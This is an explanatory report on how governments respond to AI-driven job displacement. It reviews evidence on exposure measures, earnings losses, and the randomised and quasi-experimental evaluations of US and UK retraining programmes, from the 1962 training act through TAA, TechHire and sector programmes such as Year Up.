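# How governments respond to AI job displacement: retraining, structural reform and the evidence on what works

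## Kinds of policy for displaced workers and how their effects are measured

AI job displacement is the loss of a job because AI does the work or lets fewer people do it. Governments have mostly responded with retraining, which means training for a different occupation. (Training for one's current job is called upskilling.) The United States passed its first federal retraining law in 1962, when the concern was factory automation. Since 2025, some governments and legislators have also considered insurance against lower wages, rules on layoffs, taxes on automation, basic income and public ownership. The Washington research institute Brookings noted in *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) that US federal policy barely addressed AI's effect on work before 2026, and that election-year competition then produced many proposals but no plan to coordinate them.

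### Displacement, exposure and slower hiring

Forecasts of job loss usually start from AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that around 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks AI could perform or enhance. The IMF thinks AI is more likely to help than replace about half of those workers, because their jobs involve things like responsibility for other people or errors that could have serious consequences. The assessment also warns that nobody has thoroughly checked exposure measures against what later happened to jobs.

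Scores of occupations' exposure to AI do not measure job loss. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) rated 236 US occupations. For each task, they multiplied its importance in the occupation, AI's ability to do it, the degree to which AI can do it without handing it back to a person, and an assumed adoption rate for the region and year. An occupation's score is the sum of these products, and 0.35 is the threshold for moderate risk. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 93.2% of the occupations, including judges, pass that threshold by 2030. But only the adoption rate changes over time, and it follows a curve that Gupta and Kumar chose. With their Bay Area settings, it rises from about 0.60 at the start of 2025 to 0.91 at the start of 2030. An occupation's score can therefore rise from 0.27 to 0.41 over that period, moving it into moderate risk, even though the calculation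 assumes no improvement in AI's abilities and uses no data on layoffs.

Economists call it a "displacement effect" when machines take over tasks and a "reinstatement effect" when new tasks for people appear. AI can have a displacement effect even if every worker keeps a job.

A firm can also cut its need for people without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies unfilled. Nobody is displaced, but people already out of work search for longer and newcomers find fewer openings. This seems to be what has happened in the United States. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, and that workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster. This makes it harder for policy to help, because much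 public support (notice periods, severance pay, benefits tied to past wages) begins with a layoff rather than a failure to find work.

### What losing a job costs

The classic estimate of displaced workers' earnings losses comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, published in 1993 by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They followed people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during a mass layoff in the early or mid-1980s. Because layoffs can't be assigned at random, they compared these workers with similar ones who kept their jobs. They focused on mass layoffs because workers who leave when a firm sheds a large part of its workforce are less likely to have been singled out by a manager. Long-run losses averaged about 25% of former earnings a year. Earnings had begun to fall before the workers left, and losses were substantial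 even among those who found new jobs in similar firms.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, a 2011 paper by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, used US Social Security records to estimate men's lost earnings over the twenty years after a mass layoff, giving less weight to later years. The losses came to 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Both studies cover people who had held steady jobs, so the figures don't apply to a 23-year-old who has lost a first job.

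As a rough illustration, a worker who earned $60,000 and suffers the 25 percent loss found in Pennsylvania earns $15,000 a year less. A course that raises earnings by $1,500 a year is a success by the standards of most training, but it recovers only a tenth of that loss.

Exposure scores describe a job but leave out the worker's savings, age and alternatives. A well-paid analyst in a large city and a clerk in a small town can therefore have the same score and very different prospects. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, from Brookings, combined forecasts of exposure with research on how people recover from job loss to find the workers who would have most trouble adjusting.

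### Four families of response

Training and job-search help are meant to improve a worker's chances of finding a new job. Economists call these measures, together with hiring subsidies, active labour market policy. The main US example is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), which funds most federal job training.

Income support, such as unemployment insurance, temporarily replaces part of a worker's lost pay. It can prevent a great deal of hardship without changing what the worker's next job pays.

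Rules and taxes apply to employers before or during a layoff. Brookings reports that in 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Other such measures would make automation more expensive or require firms to disclose it.

The last family of policies changes who receives income from capital, meaning profits, dividends and rising share prices. One example would be a public wealth fund that gave every citizen a stake in AI companies. According to Brookings, OpenAI described such a fund in a white paper without endorsing a specific design. The argument is that if AI shifts income from wages to owners, people can keep up only by owning assets. Structural reform includes these changes, along with reforms of tax, social insurance or employment law that alter how income is shared. Retraining helps individual workers change jobs without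 altering those arrangements.

Brookings sorts policies differently, into brakes that slow the automation of jobs, steers that influence the choices of workers and employers, buffers that reduce harm, and shifts in the role of paid work or in who shares the wealth. It counts both workforce training and income replacement as buffers, which makes some sense because both reach people around or after the time they lose a job. But it is better to judge the evidence on them separately, because they have different aims. A benefit that pays the rent for six months has worked even if the worker's next wage is no higher, whereas a training course that doesn't raise the next wage has failed. Brookings itself warns that training alone does not produce good jobs.

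### How a programme is tested

To judge whether a training course works, evaluators need to know how many of its graduates would have found work without it, since most unemployed people get a job eventually. If a provider reports that 70% of its graduates found work within six months, but 70% would have done so anyway, the course had no effect on employment. If 75% would have done so, the course reduced employment, perhaps by keeping people in a classroom when they could have been applying for jobs.

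Comparing graduates with unemployed people who never enrolled can mislead because the two groups differ in more than training. People who sign up and finish tend to have more energy, better health or someone to mind their children, and many providers also screen applicants. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who choose a programme would have done better or worse than others without it. It can also make a programme look worse than it is: if caseworkers send their hardest cases to a useful course, the course will look useless. Comparing the same people before and after a programme is also misleading, because they enrolled when they had no job and their earnings could hardly fall further.

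In a randomised trial, evaluators recruit more applicants than there are places and use a lottery, rather than anyone's choice, to decide who receives an offer. The remaining applicants form the control group. If the numbers are large enough, the two groups are alike on average in motivation, schooling and everything else, including characteristics nobody measured. Any later difference in employment is therefore due to the offer or to chance.

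Many reported results are confusing because the effect of being offered training differs from the effect of attending it. Suppose 1,000 people are offered training and 600 attend. A year later, 72% of the 1,000 are in work, compared with 70% of the control group. The effect per offer, which evaluators call "intention to treat", is the difference of 2 percentage points across all 1,000 people, including the 400 who did not attend. That is 20 extra people in work. If the offer made no difference to those 400, all 20 must be among the 600 who attended, so the effect per participant is 20 divided by 600, or 3.3 percentage points.

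That condition may not hold, because an offer letter might prompt someone to start looking for work without attending, and then the course did not produce all of the 20. The division also changes if some of the control group take the same course by another route. If 10% of them do, the offer raised attendance by only 50 percentage points, and the effect per participant becomes 4.

An official can use the effect per offer to predict the result of opening a scheme to a population like this one. The effect per participant is more useful to a worker deciding whether to give up six months. Providers tend to advertise a different comparison, between people who attended and people who did not. Suppose that, among people with offers, 78% of attenders and 63% of non-attenders ended up in work, which still averages to 72%. The course seems to raise employment by 15 percentage points, but its true effect,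 estimated from the lottery, is 3.3 points, so nearly 12 of the 15 points are selection bias.

The difference could also be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of 2 points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so this trial could not rule out that the training had no effect or did slight harm. Evaluators would need about 8,000 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. When a small trial finds "no significant effect", the result is often inconclusive.

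Even in a large trial, people in the control group can usually enrol in some other course, so the result measures only what the new programme adds to the help already available. The measured gain also includes jobs that the programme's graduates took ahead of people outside the trial. That may not matter much when there are plenty of vacancies, but it could matter a lot if AI reduces the number of openings, since training would then partly determine who gets the remaining jobs.

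Rules, taxes and changes of ownership are harder to test, because a government can seldom apply a tax to half its firms by lottery. Researchers instead look for comparisons in past policy changes. For example, they might take the change in employment in a state that passed a law and subtract the change over the same years in a similar state that did not. The result is reliable only if employment in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Evaluators can randomise cash payments to individuals, but a trial with a few thousand recipients cannot show how prices, wages and taxes would change if everyone were paid.

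### AI and employment in late 2026

The statistics on AI and jobs also lack a control group. In January 2026, the UK government concluded that hiring was falling faster in occupations exposed to AI, but that no one had established AI as the cause. It cited a McKinsey analysis in which British job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025, and by 21% in the least exposed. But firms have not necessarily adopted AI in the exposed occupations. The exposed industries also overlap with those most sensitive to interest rates, which began to rise before ChatGPT came out. Hospitality, where exposure is low, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

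Newer American payroll data have not settled the matter. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracked 25,000 firms through the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed fifth, or roughly 4% against 7% over the whole period. The gap was much wider among workers aged 22 to 25. The sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, so it misses jobs at new companies. The paper also lists studies with conflicting findings. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and total employment. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged AI use than at others. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring.

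Findings on unemployment directly conflict. A 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, used the US household survey and found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. Kaymak, writing in November 2026, found that it had risen more in those occupations. Differences in dates and exposure scores may explain some of the conflict. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll records, which limits how finely researchers can divide workers into groups. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same survey for June to August 2026 and detected no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

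Employers' own statements point to a larger role for AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts and the reasons companies give for them. Companies blamed AI for 28% of the cuts announced in November 2026 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). From January to November, they blamed it for 21%, or 142,393 jobs, up 160% on the year before (中财网, a Chinese financial site, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Announced cuts of all kinds still fell by 41% over the same months, to 692,510, though more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). These figures cover planned cuts and stated reasons, and a company that hired too many people in 2021 has reason to blame AI instead.

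The national totals are ambiguous too. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) gives the official US figures for November. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of over 90,000, yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. An ageing workforce and lower immigration can produce that combination without AI.

In *Aggregate or Structural?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) examined why the rate at which people left unemployment fell between July 2023 and March 2026. It fell most among workers with steady job histories in occupations highly exposed to AI, and the economists attribute that extra fall to AI. But these workers are a small share of the unemployed and account for at most about a third of the overall decline, while less exposed workers account for roughly half. Borovičková and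 Macaluso conclude that retraining aimed at exposed occupations may reach an important group but would still miss the larger part of the problem.

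## Retraining after automation and trade shocks, 1962–2019

The United States has run federal training programmes continuously since the early 1960s under five successive laws, and researchers have tested programmes under two of those laws in large randomised trials. The laws differed in whom they served and in who decided what trainees would learn, which matters when applying an old result to workers displaced by AI.

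### Five training laws

Congress wrote the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 (MDTA) for workers who had lost their jobs to automation. Barnow and Smith (2016) report in *Employment and Training Programs* that this purpose changed quickly, as the expected job losses did not occur and poor people soon outnumbered displaced workers. In an average year the programme enrolled about 126,000 people from disadvantaged backgrounds and 84,000 who had lost jobs. Two-thirds of trainees learned in classrooms, and the rest learned on the job with employers, who received a subsidy of up to half the trainee's wages for up to six months. The federal Department of Labor ran most of the classroom training, and states and cities had little say. Jacobs notes in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that men typically learned machine-shop work, car repair or welding, and women learned clerical work.

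Other programmes grew up alongside it, each with its own target group and application procedure. Franklin and Ripley, quoted by Barnow and Smith, called the result "a fearsome degree of fragmentation and rococo complexity". In 1973 Congress replaced MDTA with the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA), which fitted President Nixon's policy of moving decisions out of Washington. Any city or county with at least 100,000 people could now run its own programme, choosing whom to enrol and what to offer them. CETA required these local governments to serve the people "most in need", partly to prevent "creaming", the practice of picking applicants who would probably find work even without help.

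CETA lost support more because of its public jobs than its training courses. A growing share of its money paid the wages of unemployed people in temporary public posts, and Congress suspected that local governments were using it to pay for staff they would have employed anyway. One study estimated that local governments cut their own spending by the full amount of the federal funding within eighteen months of a post being funded, but a reanalysis found that this estimate depended heavily on its assumptions. After Congress capped wages and tightened the rules in 1978, local governments lost interest, and few people defended the public jobs when CETA came up for renewal in 1982.

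Its replacement, the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), banned those jobs. States supervised the local programmes, and councils made up mostly of private business members guided them. At least 90% of adults in the main programme had to have low incomes, while displaced workers had a separate programme with no income test. Staff assessed each applicant and recommended either a course or other help. JTPA also rewarded or penalised local programmes according to their results, which gave staff another reason to favour applicants who were already likely to find work. In 1992 Congress responded by requiring that at least 65% of adults in the main programme have a recognised barrier to work, such as a disability or a criminal record.

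Critics said JTPA paid for expensive training as a first resort. Federal training was also fragmented again, with 14 agencies running 150 programmes by 1994. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) brought the main services together in local job centres, which offered them in a fixed order. Anyone could use the centres' job listings and basic help. People who still could not find work could see a counsellor, and if that did not lead to a job, they could receive a training voucher. The voucher, called an individual training account, let workers choose a course from a list of approved providers, although some local offices tightly restricted that choice.

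The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA) kept the job centres and the vouchers. It merged basic help and counselling, which many centres had already stopped clearly separating, into one tier and put more emphasis on training with employers. Workers now enter through one of two streams. The adult stream is open to anyone aged 18 or over, with priority for people on low incomes when money is short. The dislocated-worker stream takes people who have lost a job and are unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry, as well as self-employed people who have lost their business and homemakers who have lost a partner's income. An analyst whose employer replaced her with AI would qualify for the dislocated-worker stream whatever she used to earn. A graduate who cannot find a first job because firms have stopped hiring juniors would have to use the adult stream.

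WIOA pays only for training costs that no other source covers. If a worker can get a Pell grant, the federal grant for low-income students, the grant pays first. In the year to June 2016 the two streams cost about $2 billion and served 6.6 million people, but training is a small part of what they provide. Jacobs estimates that about 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers.

### The JTPA trial

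In the mid-1980s an expert panel reviewed evaluations of CETA, which had compared participants with non-participants, and told the Department of Labor that only a randomised trial would give a reliable answer. The department commissioned one in 1986. Between November 1987 and September 1989, staff in 16 areas recommended services for 20,601 applicants, and a lottery then gave two-thirds of them access to JTPA and excluded the rest for 18 months. Because staff made their recommendations before the lottery, researchers could compare people recommended for a classroom course with members of the control group who had received the same recommendation.

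The trial covered JTPA's main programme, for people on low incomes, and left out the separate one for displaced workers. It tested a mixture of services. Staff recommended classroom training in an occupation to 44% of the women and about a quarter of the men. They steered nearly half of the men towards on-the-job training, many of whom received job-search help while they looked for a position.

*The National JTPA Study* (1993), the Department of Labor's report on the first 18 months, found that the offer of a place raised women's earnings by $539, or 7.2%. Men gained $550, or 4.5%, but their sample was smaller and the result could have been due to chance. The offer also raised the share of people who worked at some point during the 18 months, by 2.1 percentage points for women and 2.8 for men. Both increases were unlikely to be due to chance.

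These are effects per offer. About 65% of the women with an offer enrolled, as did 3% of the control group, so the offer raised enrolment by 62 percentage points. Dividing $539 by 0.62 gives about $870 for each woman who enrolled, close to the department's figure of $873. This estimate is probably a little too high, because it assumes that people who never enrolled gained nothing from the programme, and about half of them still had some contact with it.

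Young people who had left school did worse. Young women's earnings hardly changed, and young men with an offer earned $854 less than the control group. Nearly all of that loss fell on the quarter of young men who had been arrested before, and the department had doubts about the estimate for that group.

According to *Young Dropouts Benefit Little From J.T.P.A., Study Finds* (Olson, 1994), the final report found that over 30 months women earned an average of $1,837 (15%) more per participant and men $1,599 (8%) more. These gains exceeded the programme's low cost. A typical participant spent three or four months in it, at an average cost of about $2,400. But the women's gain was only about $60 a month, and young people still had no significant gain.

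The trial found a statistically significant earnings gain for adult women at both 18 and 30 months. Some recent accounts still describe it as a failure, and Jacobs writes that it found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, which is wrong for adult women. The claim may come from a 1996 report by GAO, Congress's auditors. *Job Training Partnership Act* used Social Security records to follow the same people for five years. Men with an offer earned $300 to $500 a year more than the control group, and the difference was significant for three years. Women with an offer earned $300 to $600 more, and the difference was significant for four years. GAO reported no significant effect after five years, although women were still about $400 ahead in the fifth year, at roughly $6,600 against $6,200.

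The Department of Labor objected that GAO had put too much weight on a significance test for one group in one year. That seems right. The women's gap in year five was about the same size as in earlier years, which is weak evidence that the benefit had disappeared. The more serious limitation is that a woman earning $6,600 a year was still very poor.

### The trial of counselling and training

The second large trial included displaced workers and separated the effect of training from the effect of advice. From November 2011 to April 2013, Mathematica, a policy research firm, and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 job centres to three groups. The first group could use only basic services. The second could also use what WIA called intensive services, mainly skills assessments and one-to-one counselling. The third could use both and apply for a training voucher.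 These limits on services lasted 15 months. The researchers had chosen the 28 local areas at random, so the results apply to job centres across the country, unlike those of the JTPA trial.

Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017) reports that, in surveys, people with access to counselling earned $7,100 (20%) more over 30 months than people with access to basic services alone. In government employment records, the gain was $3,300 (7%) over three years. The records miss self-employment and cash jobs, but they cover everyone in the trial and do not rely on memory, so the smaller figure is safer. Even that gain is surprisingly large, since the counselling group received on average only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help than the basic group. They also attended more workshops, and those who took a course (paid for from other sources) were more likely to leave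 with a certificate. Mathematica suggests that counsellors may have steered them towards better courses or supported them while they studied. The records imply a net gain to society of about $3,000 a person.

Access to training vouchers added nothing measurable to this. The third group tended to earn a little less than the counselling group in the first year or so, when more of them were in class. They then caught up but were not ahead by the end of the third year.

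The trial was a weak test of training, however, because so many people without vouchers trained anyway. Over 30 months, 50% of the voucher group enrolled in a course, but so did 41% of the counselling group, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. Even if a course raised the earnings of everyone who took it by $3,000 a year, an excellent result, the 9-point gap in enrolment would produce an average difference between the groups of only $270 a year. Ordinary variation in people's earnings could easily hide that. Mathematica therefore calls its evidence on training "inconclusive". Jacobs reports the same finding as showing that the training streams did not improve employment or earnings, a stronger conclusion than the trial supports.

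Mathematica still thinks the evidence leans against WIA-funded training. The typical trainee finished about eight months into the trial, so had around two years to benefit. But unemployment averaged about 8% in 2012, federal funding for the two programmes was at its lowest in more than a decade, and many local areas ran out of training money. Only 31% of the people who could apply for a voucher received any WIA-funded training in the first 15 months.

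### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created a separate scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It was part of President Kennedy's plan to lower tariffs, on the grounds that those who lost from freer trade should not bear the whole burden. In TAA's first six years the government approved none of the 26 applications it received, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history of the scheme by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth. Congress loosened the conditions in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Congress expanded TAA again in 2009, adding service workers and wage insurance for some people over 50,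 but let it lapse in 2022.

TAA was far more generous than the general training programmes. A group of workers from one employer petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether imports or offshoring had caused their layoffs. If the investigator approved the petition, the workers could train for about two years at public expense. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, puts the average benefits at $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment insurance.

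The two most prominent evaluations reached opposite conclusions. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) used matching to compare people who used TAA with unemployed people who had similar recorded characteristics but did not use it.

Hyman instead relied on the department's almost random assignment of petitions to investigators, some of whom approved many more than others. As an invented example, suppose that one investigator approves 70% of petitions and another 50%, and that the first investigator's workers go on to earn $4,000 more on average. If the two sets of cases are otherwise alike, the extra 20 approvals in every 100 must account for the whole difference. Approval is then worth an average of $4,000 divided by 0.20, or $20,000, to workers whose petitions only the first investigator would approve.

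| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Manufacturing workers from 2005–06 layoffs | About 300,000 displaced workers, from 20 years of records |
| Comparison group | Similar unemployed people who did not use TAA | Workers whose cases went to stricter investigators |
| Follow-up | 4 years | 10 years |
| Earnings | Lower in total, with the gap almost closed by year four | About $50,000 higher in total, with no annual gap left by year ten |
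| Benefits against costs | Net loss to society of $53,802 per participant | Annual return of 0% to 9.1% |

The $53,802 loss that Equitable Growth quotes from the 2012 evaluation includes government spending on services as well as lost wages. It leaves out any benefit from TAA making freer trade politically possible.

Several differences between the methods could explain the conflict, including how each handles workers' choice to enter TAA. A laid-off worker who expects to find a decent job within a month has little reason to start a two-year course. The people who chose TAA may therefore have had worse prospects than the people they were matched with, which would make the scheme look less effective than it was. The 2012 evaluators acknowledged that the two groups might differ in ways their data did not capture. Hyman's comparison avoids this problem because workers did not choose their investigators.

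The timing of the 2012 evaluation also put trainees at a disadvantage. They lost their jobs shortly before the Great Recession and studied for up to two or three years, so many finished when few employers were hiring. The comparison group had looked for work earlier, in a healthier market. The four-year follow-up left little time for the trainees' gains to appear.

Hyman's design has weaknesses too. It measures the effect of approval only for borderline cases, not for plants whose petitions any investigator would have approved. It also assumes that lenient investigators affected workers' outcomes only by approving more petitions. If they also worked faster, some of the gain would be due to quicker decisions. Approval brought income support as well as training, although Hyman presents evidence that the training produced the lasting part of the gain.

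On balance, Hyman's estimate is more credible for earnings because it deals with selection bias and follows people for longer. Two years of benefits at the average rates, though, cost about $50,000, roughly equal to the extra earnings, which helps explain why the estimated range of returns starts at zero. Hyman treats the range as a lower bound, partly because many approved workers never trained, which lowers the average effect. But firms that know their workers will qualify for TAA may also lay off more of them, and the estimate leaves out the harm from those extra layoffs.

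About a third of the extra earnings came from higher wages, and most of the rest from working more. In counties with high unemployment, TAA approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. The gains faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman thinks this is probably because narrow skills went out of date. If AI makes skills go out of date faster, short courses could lose their value even sooner.

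### Problems in practice

TAA reached only a small share of the workers it was meant to help. Equitable Growth cites an estimate by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the scheme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Workers who got help often waited months or years after the layoff because investigators first had to establish that trade had caused it. An equivalent scheme for AI would need investigators to decide whether AI caused each layoff, and economists still disagree about whether AI is reducing employment. Equitable Growth recommends offering most types of help to all displaced workers, whatever caused their job loss.

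Training is also expensive for trainees. Hyman estimates that TAA trainees gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied, even though the scheme extended their benefits. In the trial of WIA, about one in five trainees in the voucher group left a course before finishing. Some had found a job, and others had fallen ill or run short of money. The programmes helped only about 20% of the voucher group with costs such as transport or childcare, and the sums were small.

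Vouchers then leave workers with a very hard choice. Citing research by David Deming and colleagues, Jacobs reports that WIOA funds about 7,000 providers and 75,000 programmes in more than 700 occupational fields, with little performance data to compare them by. WIOA's headline figure, that 70% of participants were in work six months and a year after leaving, is not measured against a control group.

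Deming and colleagues estimate that about 40% of WIOA trainees prepare for low-wage support roles, especially in healthcare. Nursing assistants, among the most common, earn less than $25,000 a year. Employers need many of them, so these courses do well on a measure that counts whether people are working. Someone who used to earn $60,000 would lose more than half their income by taking a job at that wage, and the programme would still record it as a success.

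In the WIA trial, only about two in five of the people in the voucher group who trained for a particular occupation found work in it, and Mathematica concluded that the training did not always match what local employers wanted. One remedy is for employers to do more of the teaching, and WIOA loosened the restrictions on funding this. But according to Jacobs's figures for 2023–24, less than 10% of WIOA training involved paid training on the job and just 2% involved apprenticeships, whereas a third of trainees under the 1962 law learned at work.

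## Coding, data science and employer-linked training, 2010–2022

In the 2010s the American and British governments began steering workers towards programming and data science. The work paid well, employers said they could not find enough people, and the leading forecasts put it among the jobs less likely to be automated.

### Why technical work looked safe

The best-known forecast came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013. They rated 702 US occupations by how easily computers could take them over, and classed 47% of American employment as high-risk. Routine office and factory jobs were rated high-risk, while most technical and scientific jobs looked safe. As Gupta and Kumar recount, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people in the same occupation do a mix of tasks, some much harder to automate than others. Allowing for that mix cut the high-risk share to between 9% and 14% across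 the OECD's mostly rich member countries. This lowered the estimate of jobs at risk but didn't change which jobs looked safe, so it gave people little reason to doubt the career advice.

Mellors-Bourne (2024), who evaluated Britain's AI courses for the regulator of English universities, lists evidence that employers were short of data and AI skills. Between 2013 and 2018, job adverts for data scientists and advanced analysts rose by 231%, compared with 36% for all jobs. In a 2020 survey of organisations that used or developed AI, 62% could not meet their goals because staff or applicants lacked the skills. In 2021 the government estimated that British universities would produce at most 10,000 data scientists a year, when there were potentially at least 178,000 specialist data roles to fill.

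That last comparison overstates the gap because it compares one year's graduates with every role that might need filling, and people already in work could move into many of those roles. Shortage figures also go out of date. A worker who acts on them enters the job market a year or two later and competes with everyone else who took the same advice.

### TechHire and the British conversion courses

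President Obama launched TechHire in 2015. The next year his administration awarded about $150 million in grants to local partnerships to train people for technical jobs, often without a four-year degree. The Department of Labor required each partnership to include the public job-centre system, training providers and nonprofit organisations linked to business.

The department also paid for a randomised trial of five of the 53 programmes funded under TechHire and a sister scheme for parents. *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper, 2025) followed 952 people who joined the trial between April 2018 and January 2020. The courses lasted from three months to two years, so nearly everyone should have finished by the third year. In that year, 76% of the people with access to a programme worked at some point,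 compared with 80% of the control group. Both groups earned about $22,000.

If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error on that 4-point gap is roughly 5 points either way. The trial doesn't show that TechHire did harm, but any gain in employment was probably very small. The evidence on earnings is less conclusive, because a trial with under 1,000 people could easily miss a gain of $1,000 a year, although it would probably have detected the gains of several thousand dollars that the best programmes produce.

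An earlier report from the same trial, *Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Gasper, Baier and colleagues, 2023), suggests a reason for the result. According to the report, the programmes raised the share of people completing training only modestly and had trouble involving employers and finding openings for trainees. TechHire's partnerships included business organisations, but at least in these five places the programme seems to have had weak links with the firms doing the hiring.

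In Britain, the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, funded conversion courses from 2020. These were master's courses in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects. The first phase cost £13.5 million, of which £3.5 million went on developing courses and £10 million on 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each, aimed mainly at women, Black students and disabled students. About 28 institutions offered a total of 37 courses. The target was 2,500 graduates, and more than 7,600 people enrolled.

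A second phase followed. According to FE News' *OfS confirms £8.1 million boost for postgraduate AI conversion courses*, the Office for Students had allocated £18.1 million for 1,818 scholarships since April 2020, and it added £8.1 million for up to 818 more. Its February 2026 evaluation, *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme*, counts at least 16,314 enrolments over both phases. The funded courses now make up about a third of all master's provision in these subjects in England.

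The scheme filled its courses, but it is much harder to call it a success as retraining, because few of the students can have been displaced British workers. The share who normally lived in the UK fell from 56% in 2020/21 to 14% in 2022/23, and most students seem to have come from a job rather than from unemployment.

Evidence on what graduates did next is limited. Mellors-Bourne received survey replies from 265 people two months after their courses ended, of whom 45% had a new job. Among those with a new job or an offer, 88% had one directly related to the course. In the second phase, the Office for Students received 239 usable replies. Only 29% of these graduates had a new job or an offer, while 12% had started a doctorate, 13% had stayed in their old job and 46% were still looking. Among British nationals, 53% had a new job or an offer or had started a doctorate, compared with 32% of the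 others.

The drop from 45% to 29% could reflect a harder market for junior data workers, but the two samples are small and differ in composition, and neither survey has a control group. Industry involvement was weak here too. More than half of the second-phase respondents were dissatisfied with their chances to engage with employers, and universities reported 12 industry-funded scholarships instead of the 26 they had expected.

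### How sector programmes work

The staff of a sector programme first choose an industry that is hiring locally and pays workers without a four-year degree reasonably well, such as healthcare, IT or advanced manufacturing. They then treat both the employers and the trainees as customers. The economist Harry Holzer describes this method in *Do sectoral training programs work?*, published by Brookings.

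Before training begins, many programmes require applicants to read or do maths at a ninth- or tenth-grade level, roughly that of a 15-year-old. They also reject people who seem unlikely to turn up reliably, for instance because of drug or alcohol problems. Programmes screen applicants partly because the courses are demanding and partly because an employer who gets a bad recruit from a programme may not take another one.

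Employers then help write the curriculum, and trainees work towards a certificate that firms across the industry accept, so a worker can use it elsewhere if the first job ends. The length of training varies widely. Per Scholas, a New York provider, teaches IT in 15 weeks, while Project QUEST in San Antonio supports people through certificates and two-year degrees at community colleges.

During the course, a coach or case manager teaches basic work skills and helps with problems that might make someone drop out. The Department of Labor reports that TechHire also offered case management, so this step alone does not distinguish sector programmes.

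Finally, staff place trainees in jobs in the chosen industry. Year Up, a programme for disadvantaged young adults, does this through a six-month internship that follows five months of full-time classes. The internship gives the employer time to assess a candidate who has no degree and little experience, and whose application it might otherwise have ignored.

Workers with a WIOA training voucher mostly have to find out for themselves whether the jobs exist, whereas in a sector programme someone checks this before the course begins.

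### What the trials found

Year Up has the strongest results. Its main trial covered 2,544 young adults in nine cities, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) has since linked the trial to federal tax records. In the second to fifth years after enrolling, people offered a place earned an average of $9,627 a year more than the control group, in 2025 dollars. About 96% of them enrolled, so the effect per participant is almost the same as the effect per offer. The gains lasted at least ten years.

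Year Up is expensive, at about $28,290 per participant according to Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*. Employers pay $16,700 of that in exchange for their interns. Participants earn less during the programme because they are in class, but their earnings then rise by $9,627 a year, so about three years of gains exceed the full cost.

The evidence on Per Scholas comes from two trials. The first, in 2005, recruited unemployed and underemployed adults in New York. Chetty and colleagues estimated the earnings gain at $8,747 a year, with a margin of error of nearly $5,000 either way. The second was part of WorkAdvance, which tested whether four organisations could run the same kind of programme. WorkAdvance enrolled 2,564 people between 2011 and 2013. Its evaluator, MDRC, reported in 2016 that the programme cost between $5,200 and $6,700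 a person. At Per Scholas, people offered a place earned about $3,700 (26%) more than the control group in the second year.

Project QUEST, which began in 1992, has the longest record, but its trial was much smaller, with 410 people. Anne Roder and Mark Elliott, who ran the trial, found that people offered QUEST's support earned about $5,000 more than the control group in the ninth year. The programme cost a little over $10,000 a person. Holzer reports that the gains persisted after eleven years, although the later results are statistically significant only by a looser standard than most researchers use.

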